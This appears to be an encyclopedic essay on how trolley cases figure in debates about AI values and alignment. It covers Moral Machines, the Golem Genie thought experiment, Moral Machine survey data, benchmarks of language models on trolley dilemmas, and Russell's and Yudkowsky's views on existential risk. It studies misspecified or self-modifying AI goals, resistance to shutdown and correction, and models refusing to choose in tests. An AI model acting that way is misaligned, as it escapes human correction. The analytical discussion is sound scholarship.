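# The trolley problem in debates about AI alignment and the values AI should have

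## The runaway trolley and its place in "Moral Machines"

The trolley problem is a set of cases in moral philosophy in which someone can kill one person to save several, and the question of why some of these killings seem permissible and others do not. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the first case in a 1967 article on abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the problem its name and its best-known variants in papers published in 1976 and 1985. Writers on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account, later used the cases to ask what a machine ought to do when people disagree.

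### Switch and Footbridge

The encyclopedia entry *Trolley problem* (2020) quotes Foot's version, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the driver enters will die. Foot compared this with a case in which a judge can save five hostages from a rioting mob by framing an innocent man. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, but only steering the tram toward the one man seems acceptable.

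In Thomson's version, now called Switch, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. According to Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, most philosophers accept killing the one person in Switch, while most laypeople reject pushing the man in Footbridge, although the effects are the same.

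Consequentialist theories judge an act by its outcome alone. Utilitarianism, the best known of them, adds up welfare, so on the bare facts it requires killing the one in both cases. A utilitarian who wants to avoid pushing has to find some further difference in the outcomes. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the better result, so they can separate the cases, though they do not all draw the line in the same place. The doctrine of double effect allows harm foreseen as a side effect of a good and proportionate aim, but forbids harm used as a means. In Switch the lone worker's death is a side effect, since the five would live even if the worker jumped clear, whereas in Footbridge the man's body is used to stop the trolley. Other philosophers use the cases to distinguish causing harm from merely allowing it, an approach that the textbook section *Social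 Impact* traces to Foot. This distinction makes Switch harder, because Foot's driver kills somebody whichever way the tram goes, but a bystander who does nothing kills nobody. Some deontologists conclude that the bystander should not pull the lever.

People can disagree in this way even when they know every fact about the tracks, which is why the cases bear on AI. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the alignment problem into two parts. The normative problem is which values an AI system should have, and the technical problem is how to make the system reliably act on whatever values its builders intended. A train controller could go wrong in either respect. It might minimise deaths as its builders intended, in a country whose citizens think it wrong to sacrifice the lone worker. Or its builders might intend it to minimise deaths and find that it has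 learned to steer away from orange vests. Value specification, the task of stating the intended values as rules, an objective function, training data or a written document, connects the two problems, since even well-chosen values can lead to bad results if they are stated poorly.

Dale and Saad think researchers have given the normative problem relatively little attention. Many technical proposals presuppose that AI should follow human preferences, which Dale and Saad find far from obvious given humanity's moral record. Trolley cases appear to be about the normative problem. Engineers would learn from a verdict on Switch what a train controller should do, but not how to ensure that it does so.

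### From trolley drivers to software engineers

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen published *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* in 2008. (MIT's Moral Machine, a later online survey about self-driving cars, is a separate project.) In the first chapter, Wallach and Allen ask why anyone should want machine morality, and trolley cases are part of their answer.

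Wallach and Allen had already applied the trolley problem to machines in an article with the consultant Iva Smit. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) open *Why Machine Ethics?* with a driver at a fork in the tracks and ask what the reader would do, and then what a computer would do. They note that the bystander and footbridge variants prompt different intuitions, then turn to the driverless trains already running at airports and in the Paris and Copenhagen metros. They argue that as a rail network becomes more complex, a system is more likely to face something like the basic trolley case. Software engineers would have to make the decision long before any train ran away. If the train has information that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other, should the engineers let the child's age count?

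Wallach's 2009 magazine article *The Challenge of Moral Machines* starts from the same junction, this time with a signalman at the switch. Wallach then puts a robot on the footbridge next to the large man and asks whether you would program it to push him, even if you would not push him yourself. The robot might also itself jump in front of the train, which Wallach calls an unappetizing solution for humans. A case can change when a machine takes the human's place, because a robot's destruction need not matter as much as a person's death.

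Wallach concludes from the cases that most people's intuitions do not follow a simple utilitarian calculation, since most would throw the switch but only a few would push the man. The book draws a similar lesson. Peter Danielson's review, *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes its remark that trolley cases show "the complexity of human responses to ethical questions". This complexity is a problem for engineers. They are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, as Allen and colleagues observe, but moral behavior has no clear task specification.

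Neither the 2006 article nor Wallach's essay gives a verdict on the trolley case, although *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* counts *Moral Machines* as a source of "Trolley Optimism", the proposal that one can reach a verdict on a trolley case and then program vehicles to match it. The 2006 article also sets aside whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent, and discusses only how to get machines to act as if they were. Reading from the book to an audience, Wallach (2010) described its main thrust as the need for "some facsimile of moral decision making" in autonomous systems. He expects harm to large numbers of people to come from the computer systems behind power grids, financial networks and weapons, and does not see runaway trains as the main danger.

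Danielson objects that a moral faculty may be the wrong remedy even for trains. An elevator, a kind of robot train, has no trolley problem because its enclosed shaft keeps people off the track. This is a good objection where engineers can enclose the machine, but it has less force against the book's example of the 2003 blackout in the United States, when software at power plants began shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene.

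### Three designs at the junction

If the designers of a railway can list every situation its trains will meet, they can decide the response to each one in advance. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls this operational morality. A single known junction would fall under it, since the machine would only carry out the engineers' decision. He uses the term functional morality for machines that can assess moral challenges themselves, which they will need to do when they face situations their designers did not foresee. Wallach and Allen discuss top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways of building such machines.

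In a top-down design, the designer "takes a specified ethical theory and analyzes its computational requirements" and builds algorithms to match, according to the book's definition as quoted in Beavers's (2009) review, *Moral Machines*. To apply a utilitarian theory to Switch, the builders have to give the controller a way to detect people on both tracks and estimate the chance that each fails to get clear. This chance is *p* for each of the five and *q* for the lone worker. A controller that minimises expected deaths pulls the lever when 5*p* is greater than *q*. With a lookout to warn the five, *p* might be 0.1, while *q* might be 0.8 for a lone worker in ear protectors. The expected deaths are then 0.5 on the main track and 0.8 on the side track, so the controller should leave the lever alone. The philosopher's version of Switch leaves out this estimation because it makes every death certain.

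To follow utilitarianism, the controller would have to weigh not only deaths but also injuries, grief, public trust in the railway, and the further consequences of each. Allen and colleagues suspect that utilitarian principles are computationally intractable because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. The builders could limit which consequences the machine counts, but they would be choosing that limit themselves rather than deriving it from utilitarianism.

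The builders of a duty-based controller face different decisions. They might program "never cause harm to a human being" as a hard constraint, which the machine may never break, or as a soft constraint, which it may break for the sake of other goals. If the constraint is hard, they must decide whether staying on course counts as causing harm. If it does, the controller has no permitted option in Switch. If it does not, the controller stays on course and the five die. If the constraint is soft, the builders need a formula for when saving five lives justifies breaking it.

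After working through utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, Wallach and Allen conclude that top-down theorizing is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". Danielson disagrees, and his counterexample is a 2007 logic program for trolley cases by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. It implements the doctrine of double effect, which they saw was consistent with judgments that psychologists had found to be widely shared across populations. It also gives reasons for its choices that a person can follow. The program shows that a machine can apply a deontological principle to trolley cases. But the facts of a trolley case are given in advance, and much of Wallach and Allen's worry is about how a machine would get the facts in time.

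In a bottom-up design, the builders state no theory. The machine tries out courses of action and learns from rewards for praiseworthy ones, somewhat as a child does; other versions imitate evolution. For Switch, the builders would need many simulated junctions and a source of rewards. Rewarding the machine for each life saved would reintroduce utilitarianism. The builders could instead reward it for agreeing with human judges, but they would have to choose the judges and hope that the machine learns whatever feature leads people to pull the lever but refuse to push the man. Philosophers still dispute what that feature is. Wallach concedes that it is unclear what goal such a system should have. He also judged in 2009 that learning algorithms fell far short of the learning of very young children, which is now out of date. Allen and colleagues raise a doubt that has held up better, which is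 that moral upbringing is unreliable even with human children, so there is reason to question how reliable it would be with machines.

Wallach and Allen recommend a hybrid, and Beavers reports that they consider virtue ethics a good model for it. Aristotle held that people acquire good character through practice, which is a bottom-up process, while a list of virtues guides the practice from the top down. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen said the two processes often work on different time scales. An agent asks what questions it can before acting and returns to them afterwards to respond better next time. At the junction, a trained response would act within seconds, inside limits the builders had written down, and a slower review would adjust it later. The builders would need everything the top-down and bottom-up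 designs require, and they would also have to decide whether the trained response or the written limits prevail when the two conflict, as they are likely to in Switch. Allen said in the same interview that machines this sophisticated were a long way off, and that a chief goal of the book was to start a discussion of whether machines with only some of these capacities would be better than ethically insensitive ones.

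### The Golem Genie

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, discusses a far more powerful machine. This "machine superoptimizer" is extremely capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. The paper cites *Moral Machines* on the problem that, in a rule-following machine, even a single rule can contain a conflict. A rule never to harm humans fails when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. The paper does not mention the trolley, but Switch has this structure if leaving the lever alone counts as harming the five.

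Muehlhauser and Helm then ask what would happen if a machine did have a consistent moral theory and the power to carry it out everywhere. In their thought experiment, an unstoppably powerful genie will return in fifty years and demand a set of consistent moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe, forever. If it receives none, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone articulates to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories did exactly as told. Two properties make it dangerous. It has superpower, the ability to reach its goals by methods that nobody expects, and it is literal, recognizing only precise specifications and lacking the common sense people use to fill gaps in a rule.

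Under these conditions, top-down designs go badly wrong. A genie that maximises pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds, each replaying one moment of bliss. If it minimises human suffering, killing all humans painlessly would achieve its goal. If it maximises the satisfaction of desires, the easier route may be to rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Adding rules does not help much, in their view. Rules outside the machine's goals are obstacles to those goals, and a superoptimizer could delete them or build new machines without them. If the rules are part of its goals, someone has to define "harm" and "human" precisely enough for a machine that applies the definitions literally.

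Bottom-up designs don't need a definition, but Muehlhauser and Helm think they are unsafe too. A machine that learns from cases may learn a coincidental pattern, and tests on similar cases will not reveal the mistake. They quote an anecdote, possibly apocryphal, about an army's neural network that seemed to recognize tanks among trees but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The problem is worse for a powerful machine, because it will create circumstances unlike any in its training. A railway controller with the same fault would misjudge some junctions and engineers could take it out of service, but nobody could do that with the genie.

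How far this applies to real systems depends on whether they share the genie's power and literalness. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) doubted that a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence would come, though he agreed that "friendly A.I." would take considerable scientific progress. Literalness is also a less natural assumption about systems that learn from human writing and can usually tell what a loose instruction means. Even so, such a system may understand what people meant and still pursue a cruder goal it acquired in training. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every moral theory would turn out badly. They leave many theories untested, including Kantian deontology and rule utilitarianism, and invite readers to test these against a literal and very powerful machine.

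They suggest aiming for the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they want to have, instead of looking for a theory to write down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed a version of this in 2004 called "coherent extrapolated volition". They acknowledge that this leaves much open. Someone still has to decide whose values to extrapolate, and nobody knows how far different people's values would converge or whether a machine would keep those values while it improved itself.

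## Using trolley cases to decide which values an AI should have

Trolley cases supply a simple argument that somebody has to decide whose values a machine will follow, even if the machine only controls trains. A machine that controls the lever in Switch must either divert the trolley or leave it alone, and people disagree about which is right. Somebody therefore has to choose what the machine will do, or choose a procedure for deciding, and engineering skill is not enough to make that choice. If the argument is sound, engineers could solve the technical problem and the normative one would remain.

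It is hard to deny that the machine will do something. A controller with no instructions about junctions will presumably stay on course. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticises the way engineers use trolley cases but accepts this much about self-driving cars: however rare forced choices are, a car that meets one needs programming or training that lets it respond. (Whether real cars ever meet one is a separate dispute.)

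But a machine can behave in some way without acting on a value. A car might stay in its lane only because nobody thought about swerving. The argument depends on engineers being able to make the machine act consistently on whatever answer its builders choose.

### Forty million decisions

Researchers can measure how much people disagree. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a website, launched in June 2016, that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories.

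Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six features, two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The site also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members from a cast of twenty, which included a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. This allowed about 26 million different dilemmas, so the researchers did not analyse them one at a time. For each feature they estimated how much it changed a character's probability of being spared, averaged over everything else. For age, the result was

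P(spared if young) − P(spared if elderly) = 0.49.

Since exactly one group survives each crash, this means that respondents chose the young roughly three times out of four.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Respondents also favoured women over men, athletes over large people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Nearly half a million of them answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues split these respondents in two by each characteristic and found that the two halves never had opposite preferences. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

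Answers varied more between countries. The 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. In countries with more economic inequality, people distinguished more between high- and low-status characters, and in countries with stronger legal institutions, they were less inclined to spare jaywalkers.

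Most of this disagreement is about how much a feature should count, not about whether it counts for or against saving someone. Differences in weight can still produce different verdicts when two features conflict, as when the car can save either two children or three pensioners. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people disagree, but it has limits. The respondents were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues think they probably resemble the internet-connected people most interested in driverless cars. Every death in the scenarios was certain, as in the philosopher's version of Switch. The car also never used one person's body to save others, as happens in Footbridge, so the experiment did not test the distinction that made the original cases puzzling.

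The German government's ethics commission on automated driving had already proposed rules for such crashes in 2017. Like the public, it put human life above animal life. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it prohibited any distinction by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the survey. The survey therefore cannot settle whether cars should favour children, because a regulator must still choose between the experts and the public.

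### Opinion as an answer key

Some researchers have wanted to do more with the survey than describe people's opinions. LaCroix recounts that one of its authors described its original purpose as purely descriptive, but a month later three of them co-wrote a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas. Other researchers have suggested using dilemmas as benchmarks, which are datasets paired with a measure of how well a system performs on them. Benchmarks work in image recognition because people have labelled most of the pictures correctly. To make a benchmark from the Moral Machine, researchers would score a car's program by how closely its choices match those of the respondents.

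LaCroix calls this use of trolley cases a category mistake, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution. They change the details of a case until people's intuitions change, as happens between Switch and Footbridge, then look for the feature that explains the change. The result explains why people who share those intuitions have them. This may help a philosopher build a theory, but it does not provide a correct verdict for a machine to match.

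The objection succeeds if nobody can supply answers to the dilemmas that people who disagree have reason to accept. It does not need the stronger claim that dilemmas have no right answer by design. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person would reject that claim, because they think Footbridge has a right answer. LaCroix also allows that engineers could use dilemmas to check whether a machine followed a utilitarian calculation if philosophers had established that the calculation was correct, but philosophers have not established this or any other theory.

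In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that a survey cannot establish what an AI ought to do. The Moral Machine data describe what people say about hypothetical crashes, and to infer that a car ought to do what most of them say is to derive an "ought" from an "is". LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if everyone agreed on the answers, because a machine in the real world will meet rare situations that no dataset contains.

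Someone who denies that there are moral facts might reply that social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it misses the point, since researchers often present their results as measurements of how ethical a system is. The difference could matter commercially, because a manufacturer might call its car ethical when the car merely agrees with a survey. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that manufacturers also have a reason to favour whatever standard sells, and buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers.

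Awad and colleagues had already disclaimed some of this, writing that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what society prefers, and that public preferences need not decide policy. Their case for the survey is mostly practical. People who dislike the rules may refuse to buy the cars or to tolerate them on the road, and a government that gives children no priority should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. The survey team later added that experts who cannot agree could use public opinion as a tie-breaker. This is a reasonable defence of the survey as advice to decision-makers. It fits less well with their closing hope in the paper that machines will "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on, which would give public opinion a much larger role.

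The argument that somebody has to choose still holds if the benchmark objection is right. If there are no agreed answers, the people who write the controller's rule have to choose the answer themselves. LaCroix and Luccioni reach a similar position. They recommend that researchers talk about a system's values instead of how ethical it is, because researchers then have to ask whose values those are.

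### Whether a machine should push

The Moral Machine's respondents judged what a car should do, whereas Footbridge is about what a person should do, and the right answers may differ. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 blog post, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, that they do differ, because humans run on "corrupted hardware". People may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, when they usually benefit themselves. If so, the feeling that a harmful act would be for the best is poor evidence that it would be, and people do better to follow a rule against murder for the greater good even when the murder seems certain to help. Yudkowsky regards this as consequentialism applied to ways of thinking instead of individual acts.

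In Footbridge, the philosopher stipulates that pushing the man is the only way to save the five and is certain to work. A human with corrupted hardware cannot know this, but Yudkowsky thinks an AI might, if it makes well-calibrated estimates and has no tendency to be corrupted by power. He sees that tendency as a specific biological adaptation, which would not appear in an AI's code by itself. So if a well-designed AI could only push the man or let the five die, and judged it wiser to push, he would not treat this as a warning sign.

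However, he considers it a dodge when humans cite their faulty hardware to refuse the question, because the world can force such choices on us. Any legal system, for instance, reflects some answer to how many innocent people it may jail to catch the guilty. He expects a decent superintelligence to find a better third option. He also says that a single AI living among humans must consider other things, such as whether people who hear about the push will learn from its example.

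One reader objected in the comments that corrupted humans would be programming the AI, and doubted that anybody could check its full source code. Another replied that programmers are unlikely to add their own power-seeking biases deliberately, though similar biases might get in by accident. Accidental bias is the more serious worry for today's systems, because developers train language models on human writing and feedback, and a model can acquire a human bias that nobody wrote into it. A third commenter asked whether competition between several AIs might reward corrupt behaviour even if none of them initially sought power.

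Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to a well-designed AI, but an observer cannot tell whether an AI is well designed just by seeing it push the man. It may have assessed the consequences accurately, or it may have misjudged the man's weight or be pursuing the wrong goal. Engineers would need separate evidence about how it reasons before they could trust it to push. Until then, the human rule seems safer to build in, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky gives for humans to follow it.

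### How language models answer

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on trolley cases. Their choices broadly matched people's preferences for sparing humans and saving more lives, but tended to be more uncompromising.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 scenarios about a self-driving car with failed brakes, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the two options in both orders. This made 98,440 questions, which they put to 19 models. Because many models decline to choose who should die, the prompt included the start of an answer, ending "it should save", for the model to complete.

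For each of six features, Jin and colleagues calculated how often a model spared one kind of character over the other, and compared this share *m* with the human share *h* from the Moral Machine data. They combined the six differences into one misalignment score:

misalignment = √[(*h*₁ − *m*₁)² + … + (*h*₆ − *m*₆)²]

The score runs from 0, for a perfect match, to about 2.45. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points on every feature, and only three models scored below that, all of them versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1. GPT-4o Mini scored worst, largely because its preferences tended to be all or nothing. For example, it spared humans over animals every time.

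This is not clearly a fault. If people choose the young in three-quarters of cases, a model that always does so is 0.25 away from the human share, while a model that does so in three-quarters of cases matches it exactly. A model therefore scores better by reproducing the spread of human opinion, and it isn't obvious why one car's choices should vary as much as a whole population's. Jin and colleagues themselves say that the human data describe responses and do not prescribe how systems should act.

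Jin and colleagues' results on consistency are more worrying, because they do not depend on treating human opinion as correct. The researchers paraphrased each question five ways for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five versions got the same answer. In the rest, at least two of the five answers differed from the most common one. Llama 3.1 70B also gave more weight to animals' lives in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino than in others. Most models did not do noticeably worse in languages with fewer speakers.

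A model can read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) measures how each language affects the model's verdict. It tested nine models in English and Chinese, using everyday dilemmas instead of trolley cases. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, about twice the 3.5 points from changing the language of the question. A developer who checks a model's values only in English may therefore miss how it will answer people who use other languages.

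Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on dilemmas that set the greater good against moral rules. The models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. A second study, with 474 participants, found the same bias and also found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was put. Such a model may say no when a user asks whether to pull the lever, and no again when the user asks whether to leave it alone, which amounts to advice to pull it. Cheung and colleagues replicated both biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit and 491 participants. They also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning. Developers are unlikely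 to have wanted a model to favour the word "no", so this is the kind of unintended result that the technical problem is about, even though the questions that revealed it appear to be about the normative problem.

How much these answers show about a model's conduct depends on how the model is used. When a person asks for advice, giving the answer is the conduct, and a model whose advice reverses with the wording is a bad adviser whichever moral theory is true. The answers are much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it controlled the lever, because the models in these studies only produced text about imaginary situations, and researchers often had to push them to choose at all. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) then used a standard follow-up prompt to get a choice. An ordinary user might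 have received only the refusal. Developers have released much stronger models since most of these tests, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

### A limited use for the trolley

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and gave the trolley problem a small role. They agree that somebody has to choose, and that choosing an ethical theory for a system is a value-laden decision. They say the same of choosing a method for combining different people's values, since different methods may benefit different people. Like Dale and Saad, they found less research on the normative problem than on the technical one. But they think the trolley problem adds little insight into two of the main difficulties in alignment, expressing goals and modelling the context in which a system acts. A trolley case supplies the relevant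 context, so a system that handles it may still be unable to work out the context for itself.

McKinlay and colleagues do see one possible use for the trolley problem, as a baseline for developing theoretical reasoning about values, meaning reasoning about what is the case as opposed to what to do. Researchers usually test their alignment methods on their own simulations, which makes the methods hard to compare. Simple tests also tend to have an obvious answer. In one, an agent has to learn to put a rubbish bag in the bin instead of throwing it into another agent's path. The trolley problem has no obvious answer, and philosophers have discussed it at length. An evaluator could therefore compare a system's reasons with the published arguments without marking its verdict right or wrong, which would avoid LaCroix's objection.

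They warn researchers about confirmation bias and advise them to test their systems on other scenarios as well. Researchers have a further reason to do this with language models, which have probably learned from much of the published discussion. A good argument about Switch may therefore show only that a model can repeat what philosophers have written.

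## The argument that trolley cases distract from the harder problem

People who want AI researchers to spend less time on trolley cases have two separate complaints. Critics of the debate about self-driving cars say that cars do not face choices in the form of Switch or Footbridge. Some writers on alignment say that even a perfect answer to Switch would not reduce the main danger of AI, which is that a powerful machine could pursue a goal nobody intended. This second complaint would apply even if cars faced runaway-trolley choices every day.

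### What a car decides

Heather Roff, who wrote Brookings' paper on the folly of trolleys, starts from the mathematics that a self-driving car is likely to use. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the car never knows exactly what state the road is in. It has a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it as sensor readings arrive. A policy tells the car what to do given each belief. Engineers choose the rewards, and the car learns a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

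*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The number *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The bystander in Switch makes one decision and knows what each option will do, but a car makes a long series of decisions on incomplete information. Slowing down early may prevent the emergency altogether. Roff adds that a car would learn a particular response to a trolley case only if engineers specified the right answer and then trained it on hundreds or thousands of versions of the case. She would prefer a debate about more ordinary questions, such as how a system should trade energy use against comfort, or whether driverless deliveries would do much for poor districts without supermarkets, whose residents may be unable to pay for them.

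*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) extends the complaint to autonomous systems in general. It draws on legal scholar Barbara Fried's list of features that trolley cases share. In these cases, an individual rather than an institution makes a one-off decision, the outcome is certain and follows directly, and nobody asks what would happen if the same principle governed many cases. Software that a company installs in every vehicle it sells differs on nearly all these points.

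In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends accept that cars will have accidents in which someone is bound to get hurt. Their objection concerns how the cars are trained. They imagine two programmers arguing about how much of the training data to devote to unavoidable crashes. More crash data might make the car worse at ordinary driving, and might even make it crash more often. Suppose that training a fleet to spare the larger group would save 40 lives a year in such crashes but cause 100 more deaths in ordinary traffic. A programmer who had learned from Switch to save the greater number should then leave the crash data out, even if the car would sometimes hit five people to avoid one. The verdict on the single case would not carry over to the car, because the programmer would be applying the principle to the design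 of the whole training set.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives the best defence of using the cases. He argues that they would be relevant even if no car ever faced one. They help philosophers find out which properties of an act matter morally, just as the ideal gas law helps physicists predict how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. Keeling uses the cases against researchers who want avoiding harm to be a car's main safety goal. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is morally permissible for the car to brake instead. If so, the amount of harm is not the only thing that matters morally.

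He has a similar reply to the point about uncertainty. On the standard model of decisions under risk, the car chooses the act with the highest value of

*cr*(*ω*₁)*u*(*x*₁) + … + *cr*(*ωₙ*)*u*(*xₙ*),

where each *ω* is a way the world might be, *cr* is the car's degree of belief in it, and *u*(*x*) is the moral value of what the act would lead to there. Trolley cases cannot help anyone estimate *cr*, because they make one outcome certain. They can help someone decide what belongs in *u*, which has to include something before the car can calculate anything. Keeling also grants that they will not help engineers build a car that crashes less.

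Keeling's defence seems right, though limited. It is compatible with what Basl and Behrends say, because even with a complete account of *u*, engineers would still have to work out which training data would best serve it. The existing social contract around driving may also offer simpler answers. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) presents one researcher's view that this contract should apply to automated cars too, which would largely settle the matter. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley calls the car cases overstudied, though he thinks other conflicts between values matter for AI.

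### Russell and Yudkowsky on moral dilemmas

The best-known statement of the alignment writers' complaint comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that some people misunderstand his approach to AI as an attempt to equip machines with "ethics" or "moral values" so that they can resolve moral dilemmas. People often bring up "so-called trolley problems", he writes, because of their supposed relevance to self-driving cars. He argues that moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, whereas "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma", and that machines could get most dilemmas wrong, whatever that would mean, without catastrophe for humanity.

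Russell later used the same passage to answer Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, who had written that there is no universal agreement on the values AI should align with. Russell replied that he knows nobody in alignment who plans to put a single universal set of values into a machine. Gardels printed the reply and the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*, but with an ellipsis in place of the sentence about trolleys.

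Russell wants a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an act that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine waits, and the user lets it go ahead only when the act is good, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Russell proves that deferring is never worse than acting if the user stops all the harmful acts and no others. A runaway trolley may leave no time to ask, so the machine would have to guess and might guess wrong, but Russell thinks humanity could survive that mistake.

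Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets a much lower bar. Yudkowsky thinks that people are on course to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that kills everyone. He would accept a machine that could carry out some decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. When he calls alignment difficult, he is not referring to giving a machine exact human values or getting it to produce "satisfactory arguments about moral dilemmas which sorta-reasonable humans disagree about". Because he holds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he considers trolley problems "not an interesting subproblem".

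Yudkowsky does not think a billion deaths would be a good result. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in making extinction less than almost certain, and that someone who had managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He also requires the machine to be powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one.

### Whether wrong answers are survivable

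Neither writer sets out a formal argument against working on trolley cases, but their remarks suggest one:

1. If machines resolve moral dilemmas wrongly, humanity will survive the mistakes.
2. If people build a very powerful machine and fail to give it any of the values they intended, humanity may not survive.
3. Engineers can give a machine the values they intend without first resolving moral dilemmas.
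4. Researchers should therefore work on getting intended values into machines, not on resolving dilemmas.

One objection to the claim that wrong answers are survivable is that machines repeat their mistakes. If every railway in a country installs the same controller, a mistake about Switch will recur wherever a train runs away. The problem is serious, but the number of deaths depends on the number of accidents, and people can notice the pattern and replace the controller.

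Optimisation is a bigger threat. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) discusses one reason to think a very powerful machine could turn a slight error in its values into a disaster. Let *U* measure what is truly valuable, and let *V* be a slightly wrong version of it. Ordinary outcomes that score well on *V* usually score well on *U* too. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where this correlation may break down. The outcome with the highest *V* may then be no better by *U* than one picked at random. Alignment writers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, and says it would need an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

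Moral theories can likewise agree on a trolley case but disagree about what the future should contain. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would probably pull the lever in Switch. With complete control of the future, however, the classical utilitarian would seek bliss everywhere and the negative utilitarian would seek an empty universe, much as the Golem Genie might if it had to minimise suffering. If a powerful enough machine maximised what one side values, humanity's survival could therefore depend on a disputed question in ethics. Russell allows for this in an endnote about anti-natalists, who believe it is wrong for humans to reproduce. He writes that if humanity's existence counts as a moral dilemma, he does want machines to resolve that one the right way.

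The obvious reply is that nobody should build a machine that maximises a moral theory without limit. Carlsmith similarly says in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safe AI does not require long-term goals we would be happy to see a machine optimise extremely hard. I think this reply rescues the claim for most dilemmas, but it has a drawback.

 It holds only if the machines accept limits and correction, and making them do so is part of the technical problem.

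### How likely the failure is

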